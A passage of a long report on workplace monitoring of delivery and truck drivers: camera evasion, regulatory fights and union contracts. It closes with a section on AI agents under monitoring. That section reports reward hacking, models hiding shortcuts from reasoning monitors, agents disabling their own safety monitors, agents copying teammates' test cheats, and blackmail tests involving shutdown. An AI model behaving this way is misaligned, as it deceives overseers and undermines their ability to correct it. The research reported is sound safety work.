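False alerts might also make some drivers more careful. For example, a driver who keeps a very long gap will get fewer false alerts when someone cuts in. But driving this way takes time, and drivers could get rid of false alerts more easily by covering the lens.

### Stickers and yellow lights

A driver in Shepherdsville, Kentucky, told Vice that most drivers at his company put stickers over the cameras. He said managers didn't tell them to do it but didn't ask about it, because they cared only about getting the packages out. A sticker blocks false alerts as well as correct ones, so frequent false alerts give even drivers who rarely break the rules more reason to cover the camera.

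Several other drivers said they had adapted to the camera by stopping twice at stop signs, once where the camera system required it and again where they could see the cross traffic. Stopping twice takes longer, but US traffic law generally requires the first stop anyway if there is a marked stop line. The camera may therefore have improved compliance with the law, even if drivers found it a nuisance.

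Drivers' reaction to yellow lights is more worrying. One driver in the DAIR interviews said she was expected to slam on the brakes when a light turned yellow, whatever was behind her, to avoid risking a red-light event. The scoring helps to explain this, since one red-light event counted as much as 10 stop-sign events. Hard braking could also trigger an event, but the documents don't list it among the camera measures on the contractor's scorecard.

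*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites research on London bus drivers who similarly changed how they drove to avoid flags or beat their previous scores. The paper's own study of 200 Reddit posts and 10 interviews with workers in various industries found that people mostly resisted surveillance individually, with technical tricks or by quitting. Some Amazon contractors objected openly. Two in Portland ended their contracts in 2021, and their lawyer's letter cited the cameras as one way Amazon exerted unreasonable control over their businesses.

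### Contractors who switched off the safety app

Before the cameras, Amazon relied on Mentor, the phone app that marked Pablo down. Mentor scores acceleration, braking, cornering, speeding and phone use on a scale from 100 to 850. Contractors could earn certain bonuses only if their drivers averaged above 800. Drivers with low scores could also get fewer shifts or stop receiving a full day's pay when they finished early, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Ups Surveillance of Contract Drivers*.

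Contractors also earned money by delivering packages quickly. Vice's *Amazon Drivers Are Instructed to Drive Recklessly to Meet Delivery Quotas* reports that drivers had to deliver more than 400 packages in a shift. Over 10 hours, that leaves 90 seconds per package, including driving, although a driver may deliver several packages at one stop. A long-haul trucker loses little time fastening a seat belt, but a van driver may have to do it more than a hundred times a day. If the belt adds four seconds to each of 150 stops, the driver loses 10 minutes.

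Some contractors met both targets by having drivers work carefully for part of the day and then log out. Drivers in five states told Vice that their companies had ordered them to sign out of Mentor, turn on airplane mode or shut off their phones during a shift. Screenshots support several of these accounts. A dispatcher near Atlanta told drivers to stay logged in for at least two hours, "no more no less". In Romulus, Michigan, a dispatcher for the contractor Prime Presence wrote to a driver whose shift had begun at 7:20, "We sign out of Mentor at 11am everyday". That driver was under constant pressure to finish a 10-hour route in seven.

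Two hours of careful driving could therefore produce a good score for a 10-hour day. The contractor organized this evasion, which left the other eight hours unrecorded. Levy had seen carriers do much the same with electronic logs. Two drivers also said their companies told them not to enter defects in the app's daily vehicle inspection, because Amazon would then take the van off the road.

Amazon called the behavior unacceptable. It told Vice that it was misleading to call such tricks necessary, since "more than 90%" of drivers finished ahead of schedule while following all safety procedures. That leaves up to a tenth of drivers who did not. Amazon did not explain how it had checked, and the figure would be too high if it counted drivers as compliant because their phones had recorded no violations. After Vice asked for comment, at least one delivery station announced a raise and stopped using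 driving scores to set bonuses.

A camera fixed to the van is harder to switch off than a phone app, so it closes this loophole, but it doesn't change the delivery targets that made contractors want a loophole.

### Amazon's safety figures

Amazon says the cameras work. In September 2021 a spokesperson told Vice that accidents had fallen by 48 percent in vans with the cameras. By the company's figures, stop-sign and signal violations had also fallen by 77 percent, distracted driving by 75 percent, driving without a seat belt by 60 percent and following too closely by 50 percent. In February 2023 it told Royle that the collision rate across its network had fallen by 35 percent. The later figure may be lower because it covers more vans or measures something different.

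The violation figures presumably came from the cameras themselves, so they would also have fallen if drivers covered the lens. Crashes are much harder to hide, which makes the collision figures more informative. But Amazon gave no crash counts, mileage or comparison group, and the field trials with coaching recorded too few crashes to support or contradict a fall of this size. Because Amazon fitted the cameras in stages, it could have compared crashes per mile in vans with and without them over the same weeks.

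Vote Smart's *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment* includes a contrary estimate. Using injury reports that employers file with the government, researchers put injuries among contractors' drivers at 18.3 per 100 workers in 2021, up 38 percent from 2020. The cameras arrived in 2021, but the estimate covers all work injuries, including any from lifting parcels or falling on steps. Crashes could have fallen while other injuries rose, for instance if drivers drove more carefully and then rushed on foot to make up the time.

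### AI agents that act on the alerts

In the system Amazon introduced in 2021, software detected events and people decided much of what followed. The camera sellers have since begun to automate that work with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. Netradyne announced four on June 16, 2026. A coaching agent uses goals the manager sets to choose which drivers need attention, and prepares each session with the driver's history, top alerts and a plan for improvement. An incident response agent compiles the record of a collision, including video and a reconstruction, and sends it to the people who need it. The other two, one to give drivers recognition and one to write reports, were due in the third quarter of 2026.

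Netradyne's announcement lists coaching sessions among the things that "run automatically". Akkarachittor (2026), the company's chief product officer, writes more specifically in *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations* that the agent prepares the session and the manager still holds the conversation. The announcement does not mention Amazon, so it is unclear whether Amazon's contractors use the agents.

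Motive's agents deal with drivers more directly. FleetOwner's *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime* (2026) reports that they can contact drivers, open maintenance work orders and alert managers. Earlier that year, Work Truck reported that Motive's assistant would soon call drivers through the dashcam when it detected fatigue, and tell them to pull over and rest even if no manager was available. If a driver is falling asleep, a call within seconds could prevent a fatal crash. A false alarm would make the driver stop briefly for no reason, which can matter on a tight schedule. In 2021, a driver in Kentucky complained that a yawn could lead to an order to pull over for 15 minutes, according to the BBC.

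Ranking drivers for coaching by their number of alerts carries a subtler risk. The driver in the earlier example commits 2 violations in 200 situations. A colleague in heavier traffic might also commit 2 violations, but in 600 situations. With the same camera, the first driver gets about six alerts and the second about 14. An agent using this ranking would send the second driver to coaching first, although that driver breaks the rules less often per situation. Netradyne says its scores take the full context into account and give credit for safe driving, which could correct for this if it works well.

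Automation may also remove the person most likely to notice a mistake. Pablo's manager accepted his explanation after checking the video. A manager who receives a finished coaching plan has less reason to open the clip, especially if the agent is meant to save time. But the same technology could make appeals much easier. The Washington contractor gave up on them partly because of the work involved. An agent could find each disputed clip, compare it with the written definition of the event and draft the appeal, though none of the four agents that Netradyne announced does this.

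## Surveys, court cases and union contracts over monitoring in the cab

Drivers have objected openly to monitoring in surveys, in court and through unions. Their objections delayed a federal mandate and won UPS drivers limits on cameras, but have seldom ended monitoring.

### How drivers rate the cameras

For *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*, published in April 2023, the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) asked drivers to rate the cameras from 0 to 10. The 650 drivers then using one gave an average rating of 2.24. The full sample was 2,100 drivers, legal experts and insurers, according to Leslie (2024), *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras*. ATRI is the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams*. A carriers' group has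 little reason to exaggerate drivers' dislike of a product that carriers buy, so the low rating is fairly credible.

Long-haul drivers have a particular reason to object to cameras in the cab because they live in their trucks, as CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras* points out.

Drivers' approval was 22 percent higher for cameras that save video only around an event, such as hard braking, than for cameras that record continuously. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Highlighted Research* reports that approval was 87 percent higher when carriers used the video for specific measures to prevent crashes. Leslie's examples of preventive uses include training and coaching.

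Those percentages are increases over a low rating. If 2.24 is the average for all current users, drivers whose carriers did not use the video for prevention must have given an average of 2.24 or less. A rating 87 percent higher is at most 4.2, still below the middle of the scale. By the same reasoning, event-based cameras scored at most 2.7.

The comparison also can't show that changing policy would raise approval, because carriers that use video to train drivers may treat them better in other ways. Approval was higher among drivers with more experience of the cameras, which could mean that drivers get used to them or that those who hated them moved to carriers without cameras.

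Drivers, lawyers and insurers agreed that carriers should restrict the video to people who need it, mainly safety managers. ATRI also advises carriers to turn the camera off when the truck is in park, let drivers see their own footage and delete clips that show no incident. Leslie notes that privacy matters especially to women drivers, which fits Levy's account of drivers who keep a toilet in the cab.

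Drivers' objections have had some effect even where no union or court was involved. *Truck Drivers Mistrust Driver-Facing Cameras* (Wendt, 2023) lists drivers' privacy concerns among the reasons carriers gave ATRI for not using the cameras.

### What carriers gain from the video

Carriers want the video partly to defend themselves after a crash. Legal and insurance experts told ATRI that driver-facing footage, when available, clears the driver in 52 percent of insurance claims and 49 percent of lawsuits, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*. They also estimated that it leads to a settlement instead of a trial in 86 percent of cases.

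Suppose a car cuts in front of a truck and the truck hits it. A road-facing camera can show the car cutting in, but the other side's lawyer may still argue that the trucker was looking at a phone and could have braked sooner. A driver-facing camera can rebut that argument if it shows the trucker watching the road. If it shows the trucker looking at a phone, the carrier learns early that it should probably settle.

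The same experts thought the road-facing camera was the better defense. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they estimated it clears the driver in 63 percent of cases and helps prove negligence in 36 percent, compared with 49 and 39 percent for the driver-facing camera. These figures are lawyers' impressions, many of them from the defense side, and not counts of cases. But they suggest that a carrier can get much of the legal benefit without filming the driver, and that a driver-facing camera is useful in the cases that road footage doesn't settle.

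Plaintiffs' lawyers can also use footage against the carrier. If they obtain months of continuous video, they can search it for every yawn and sip of coffee. For this reason, 88 percent of the legal experts preferred event-based cameras. They also favored less sensitive triggers, because a clip wrongly labeled as risky driving can look like evidence of negligence. The carriers' lawyers therefore largely agree with the drivers about how much to record.

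Drivers disliked carriers using the cameras to punish them, while the legal experts considered punishment necessary, presumably because a carrier that sees dangerous driving and does nothing looks negligent after a crash. Insurers favored coaching based on the video, rating it 7.9 out of 10, and thought it worked better soon after the event.

Deleting routine footage protects drivers' privacy and leaves less for an opposing lawyer to search, but it can also remove a clip that a driver needs to dispute an alert. A carrier could let the driver see and save each clip before deleting it.

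### The recorder rule that a court struck down

The electronic recorder rule that FMCSA issued in 2010 was much narrower than the later mandate. A carrier would have to fit recorders in all its trucks for two years only if a federal review found violations of the hours rules at a rate of about 10 percent or more. FMCSA expected the rule to affect about 2,800 carriers in the first year and 5,700 in each later year.

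Three drivers and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) challenged the rule. FMCSA argued that they could not sue because none of the drivers was yet subject to an order to install a recorder. The court disagreed, noting that a driver who had never broken the rules could be forced to use a recorder because of violations by other drivers at the same carrier.

The drivers won on a narrow point in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*. Federal law allows carriers to use monitoring devices in trucks to track productivity, but it requires any rule on the devices to "ensure that the devices are not used to harass vehicle operators". Judge Wood (2011) wrote that FMCSA had ignored this requirement. The word "harass" appeared only once in the agency's whole explanation of its rule, in a section on its legal authority.

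FMCSA's lawyer told the court that carriers would use the recorders only to monitor productivity, but the agency had written in the rule that they were for safety and not workplace productivity. FMCSA also argued that its study of privacy covered harassment. Wood answered that privacy and harassment are separate problems. A dispatcher can harass a driver using information that the carrier is entitled to have.

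The court told FMCSA to find out what kinds of harassment existed, how common they were and how the devices would affect them. It suggested comparing carriers that already used recorders with carriers that did not. It did not decide whether the recorders were worth their cost or whether they violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. FMCSA therefore had more work to do but could still require the devices. In February 2011, six months before the decision, the agency had already proposed extending the requirement to far more carriers.

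### FMCSA's harassment survey

FMCSA then commissioned the comparison the court had suggested. *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014) reports interviews with 628 drivers at 24 truck stops in April and May of that year. Of the drivers, 341 used electronic logs and 285 used only paper. Each driver considered 14 things a carrier might do, some helpful and some not, and said how often each happened and whether it counted as harassment.

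The table shows the share of drivers who experienced six of them at least once a month. The differences are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last three.

| What the carrier did | Paper logs | Electronic logs |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted off-duty time with a message at an inappropriate time | 23% | 37% |
| Made the driver wait over two hours between loads without pay | 30% | 41% |
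| Paid the driver for customer delays | 53% | 63% |
| Asked the driver to work when the driver felt fatigued | 16% | 12% |
| Asked the driver to log hours inaccurately to get more work time or delay a break | 11% | 9% |
| Changed the log to give the driver more work time or delay a break | 7% | 10% |

Drivers with electronic logs were also about twice as likely to say their current carrier had contacted them to ask why the truck was not moving (23 percent versus 11 percent). Many of these calls may have been polite and reasonable, unlike the dispatcher's messages that Levy described.

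FMCSA concluded that harassment was rare and that electronic logs did not make it more common. The second conclusion is stronger than the data allow. After adjusting for carrier size, 48 percent of drivers with electronic logs and 42 percent of those with paper logs had at least one experience a month that they considered harassment. The p-value of 0.47 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 10 percentage points fewer with electronic logs to 22 points more, so the survey could easily have missed a large effect.

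Most drivers with electronic logs worked for bigger companies that had chosen the devices, so the survey has the same weakness as the early crash studies of voluntary adopters.

Whether harassment was rare depends on who defines it. Only 28 percent of the drivers said a carrier asking them to drive when they felt fatigued would be harassment, and 42 percent said nothing on the list would be. Fourteen percent were asked to drive fatigued at least once a month, but only 4 percent both had this experience and called it harassment.

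The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Attitude of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014) objected to this way of counting. The review left out the seven items that hardly any drivers minded and counted the others whether or not drivers called them harassment. It then multiplied the results by the 2.3 million drivers it expected the mandate to cover, and estimated that carriers would ask 276,000 drivers with electronic logs to work fatigued every month.

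The Foundation is right that a request can be dangerous whatever the driver calls it. But the figure does not show that the devices cause dangerous requests, which were at least as common among drivers with paper logs. The survey supports the view that pressure on drivers was widespread, but does not establish how much the devices added to it.

FMCSA also surveyed 865 carrier representatives, and 13 percent said their company had asked a driver to work longer than the rules allow. (The Foundation gives 18 percent for carriers with electronic logs, but FMCSA's figures work out to about 14.) Of the carriers that had made such requests, 67 percent said drivers sometimes refused, and 5 percent said they had threatened drivers who did. Although these last two figures come from only 108 carriers, and some others surely did not admit to making threats, many drivers evidently could refuse.

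### The ban on harassment and its limits

In response to the court, regulators included the ban on harassment, the mute function and the limits on editing logs in the 2015 rule. The rule also lets drivers see their own records without asking the carrier. An inspector sees the truck's location to within about a mile, or about 10 miles during personal use, but the carrier may still track the truck as precisely as it likes with its own system.

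A driver can file a written complaint of harassment, but FMCSA can fine the carrier for it only after finding that someone broke the hours limits or drove while ill or fatigued. The fine is added to the penalty for that violation. If a dispatcher sends 20 messages and the driver stays in bed, FMCSA cannot fine the carrier for harassment. If the driver gives in and drives exhausted, the complaint may have to describe the driver's own offense, which gives the driver a reason not to file one.

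OOIDA sued again, and the same appeals court upheld the rule in October 2016. The court accepted FMCSA's definition of harassment and held that any search the devices involve is reasonable in an industry as heavily regulated as trucking. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Face scans in Illinois

Drivers have had another legal route in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires a company to get written consent before it collects biometric data such as a scan of face geometry. Truck drivers sued the camera company Lytx under this law, alleging that its AI scanned their faces to work out what they were doing. Lytx, formerly called DriveCam, made the recorders that Hickman and Hanowski tested.

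Lytx settled for $4.25 million without admitting that it broke the law, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025), which puts the number of truckers in the case at 3,600. If that figure is right, the settlement came to about $1,180 each before lawyers' fees, slightly more than the $1,000 the law sets for a single negligent violation.

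Because the case ended in a settlement, it did not establish whether software that checks for a phone or drooping eyelids is scanning face geometry in the legal sense. The law also lets an employer make consent a condition of the job, as Amazon did with the form its van drivers had to sign. A driver who refuses can keep their face out of the system but may lose the job.

### The UPS contract

A union can bargain over what the camera does. UPS began fitting Lytx devices in its delivery vans before its 2023 contract talks with the Teamsters, the union that represents its drivers. UPS said it was testing an outward-facing camera and an in-cab sensor that warned the driver aloud, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*. *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, from the dissident Teamsters faction Teamsters for a Democratic Union, reports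 that the contract then in force stopped UPS from firing a driver based solely on such technology but allowed milder discipline.

The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) sets these terms:

| Equipment | What UPS may do | What UPS may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing camera | Nothing; UPS must disable any such function and show the union proof on request | Record or monitor activity in the cab |
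| Driver-facing sensor | Sound an alert for distracted driving; identify coaching needs during training or the first 30 days | Use it in discipline, or as the only reason to reject a new driver |
| Forward-facing camera | Film the road | Use it for discipline |
| GPS and vehicle data | Use them alongside other evidence | Discipline an employee on these data alone, except for dishonesty |

Under UPS's union contract, dishonesty means intending to defraud the company, and failing to remember accurately what the data show is not dishonest in itself. If the data are the only evidence of an infraction, UPS can issue a warning only if it has already talked to the employee about an identical one.

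Members ratified the agreement in August 2023 (Hadero and Ott, 2023, *UPS drivers are rolling in dough as union spikes the ball*). The union's 2022 agreement with DHL, which covered 3,500 workers, already included similar language, according to Teamsters for a Democratic Union.

The union's leaders described the terms as stronger than they are. Solomon quotes the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, as saying that UPS "cannot use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers", but the contract lets UPS use GPS data if it also has other evidence. In a summary for members, the Teamsters (2023) wrote that UPS would use the sensors only to train new drivers. The sentence in the contract could mean that, or that only the coaching is limited to new drivers and the alerts apply to everyone.

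UPS has followed the second reading. It told a local branch of the union, in a letter quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, that since September 2023 the sensor had given audible alerts to the driver only. It also said that it had disabled video recording and that managers could not see the alerts in Lytx's system.

One UPS driver, Wayne Adkins, took several of the devices apart and filed a grievance. He found that the "sensor" is the same kind of image sensor used in the forward-facing camera, and that Lytx's patents call it a camera. He seems to be technically right, since software can't detect a phone in a driver's hand without an image. The World Socialist Web Site concludes that UPS is violating the ban on inward-facing cameras. That is less certain, because the same paragraph of the contract expressly permits driver-facing sensors, so it both bans and allows the device.

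Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* says managers in some areas have called in experienced drivers to question them about distraction alerts. The contract forbids this under either reading. If accurate, the reports also cast doubt on UPS's statement that managers can't see the alerts, although a manager riding along could have heard one. The group itself says Lytx has confirmed that the devices do not record audio or video inside the van.

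A driver in the van can't check any of this, because someone can switch recording back on in software without changing how the device looks. A cover over the lens would be visible proof that nobody was watching, but it would also stop the alerts. ATRI advises carriers that don't want driver-facing cameras to avoid products that contain an inactive one. This may be because a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why the carrier had turned the camera off.

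The terms may also reduce safety somewhat. The contract lets UPS give experienced drivers the alerts but bars it from using them for coaching, and in the trial by Bell and colleagues, warning lights with coaching worked better than warning lights alone. But fear of the boss may explain part of that improvement, and the contract aims to remove that fear.

### Whether having a say reduces quitting and evasion

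Levy's interviewees talked about quitting over the devices, but neither survey can show how many drivers did. FMCSA's interviewers worked at truck stops, so they missed the drivers who had left, and ATRI's average of 2.24 comes from drivers who still worked with a camera. Among those who remained in 2014, 92 percent of drivers with electronic logs and 94 percent of those with paper logs were satisfied with their jobs, an insignificant difference. Carriers that install cameras in stages could compare how many drivers leave before and after each group of trucks gets them.

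Drivers who have some control over a camera might also be less likely to cover it. If alerts never reach a manager, a false alert is just annoying, and a driver loses little by leaving the lens uncovered. But none of the surveys, rulings or contracts described here tests whether this happens. Comparing UPS with Amazon's contractors would not show whether it does, because UPS drivers also have a union to defend them and no bonus that depends on camera scores.

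A carrier could test the idea without much trouble by installing the same cameras at all its depots and letting drivers at a randomly chosen half help set the rules on who sees the video and when the camera is off. The system that Hickman and Hanowski studied already logged clips with a blocked view. Counting these clips at each depot would show whether drivers who helped write the rules covered the lens less often.

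## How AI agents have behaved under monitoring

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task hundreds of times and change one detail of the monitoring, which nobody could do with truckers. Researchers have learned a good deal this way about what makes agents cheat, or stop mentioning that they cheat, but much less about agents' motives.

### Actions, written reasoning and grades

A company that runs an AI agent can log every command the agent issues, every file it changes and every message it sends. The company can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many AI models write out before they act, and grade the result, for example by running tests on code the agent wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

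The monitor is often another AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that such monitors review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and that companies use them to block harmful actions.

An agent's written reasoning is valuable because the same action can be innocent or dishonest. An agent that edits a test file may be repairing a broken test or rigging it, and the reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes one way to measure how informative the reasoning is. Researchers change something in the agent's environment, then check whether the reasoning gives a monitor evidence of why the agent's behavior changed.

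The reasoning is not a complete record, though, because a model may solve a problem without writing out the steps, or may have enough control over its reasoning to leave something out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, and predicts that this monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

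Grades can also change how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another AI model that reads the transcript. If a monitor's findings count toward the score, they also affect what the model learns.

Training of this kind can encourage reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Take a coding task that a model cannot solve honestly, where passing the tests earns 1 point and failing earns 0. The model could take a shortcut by writing code that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. If the grader deducts *p* points whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, the possible scores are:

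| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 − *p* |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |

If the penalty *p* is above 1 point, honest failure scores better than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. To change that, the grader must also detect silent shortcuts, perhaps by reading the code. If it catches them with probability *q* and deducts the same penalty, honest failure scores better on average than a silent shortcut only when *pq* > 1. With a penalty of 2 points, the grader would have to catch more than half of the silent shortcuts.

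### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

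*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to the frequency of terms related to hacking. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. So the model was probably taking more shortcuts while writing less about them.

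By a rough calculation, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and left out 11. If shortcuts increased by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and left out 46. The number it left out had roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned had fallen by only a tenth. An overseer who counted suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement, although the model's behavior had become worse.

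In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent increase, because a shortcut that passes the tests earns points with or without a penalty on the reasoning. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures do not show how often Google's released models hide shortcuts.

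These results don't require a model that wanted to hide anything. Leaving out the penalized terms earned a better score, and training made whatever scored better more common. An overseer still ends up with a less complete record, much as if the model had evaded the monitor on purpose. (Offense displacement among truckers was different, because there a monitored violation seemed to give way to an unmonitored one, whereas here the same violation continued with less trace.)

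Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, recounted in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), supports that policy. The researchers deliberately based part of the training reward on a monitor's reading of the agents' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

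Other companies have accidentally let graders see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes for three models. At OpenAI, a grader that saw the reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the model's score on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant.

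Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers this moderately strong evidence that the accident did no damage, but gives an example of harm that the checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, or about 15 in every million attempts overall. Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

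OpenAI's result is compatible with Google's because Google penalized shortcuts, which the reasoning often mentioned, whereas the reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave. But hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it. The same review points out that training on a model's outputs alone can also change what it writes in its reasoning.

Agents' motives are also hard to establish outside training. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

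### Agents that saw a teammate cheat

Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments that varied what each agent could read about its teammates' work, without changing the model itself as Google's penalty did. The experiments had 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model submitting work in one round as one agent. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

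Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. If the right answer for some input was 6, the test might require 7, so every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by making its program return 7 for that one input.

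In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of code that teammates had submitted. The system automatically labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. One of those tests was faulty, so the system accepted code written to cheat and rejected correct programs.

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated in different conditions. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

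| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
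| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

One sentence about how the system accepted code was enough to start agents cheating, before they had any example to copy. A single accepted cheat then made cheating almost universal. Cheating also rose sharply in two other OpenAI models, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Vaid also reports that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Those figures come from teams that produced their own records. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on them would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. The experiments with planted records avoid this bias, so the rise from 44 to 96 percent is the better estimate of the effect for Luna.

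In experiments with networks of 256 agents, the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the round after its first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

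### Rejections, audits and warnings

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat does little to prevent further cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated themselves. It is unclear how many of the 59 did so because of what they saw, since the experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. Luna agents with nothing to copy cheated from almost never to 44 percent of the time, depending on what they knew about acceptance.

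The other label experiments show more clearly that an overseer's verdict matters. Adding one line about a reversed acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent, a worthwhile reduction that still left most agents cheating. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record in future experiments to see whether this stops cheating from spreading.

Honest agents could also reduce cheating by posting early warnings in the team chat. When the shared record contained an unlabeled cheat, a warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But an honest agent's note explaining the problem above its own code in the shared record made almost no difference. Warnings also worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat.

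Some of the habit carried over to a second problem, which came with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. Both problems were in one conversation, so the agent could still see the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The experiment doesn't show a lasting change in the model, whose training had ended.

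Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Not all Claude models are resistant, though. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a different set of tests, by the safety firm Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, though. In one example, an agent freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion, which could be carelessness as easily as an attempt to fool the grader.

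### Permission or a working method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the label as permission, or they may simply learn from the teammate's code how to pass a test that every correct program fails.

The permission explanation fits the effect of changing only the label. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning; one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The label experiments are better evidence, because written reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's behavior. Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. This is only weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap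 considerably.

But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. Agents working alone cheated more often, in 12 of 60 cases instead of 4, after seeing a working cheat with no author or label. In that experiment, attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. Both explanations are probably partly right.

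Neither requires an intention to deceive. The agents broke an explicit rule, but they put the cheat in code that an overseer could read, and the system had notified many of them that such code would be accepted. This is closer to gaming than to evasion. A test that agents could pass only by hiding the cheat from a reader would better measure their willingness to conceal it.

### Training for the test

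Overseers also test models by placing them in difficult situations and recording what they do. But training can improve the test results without improving much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, an agent learns from company email that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair.

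Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
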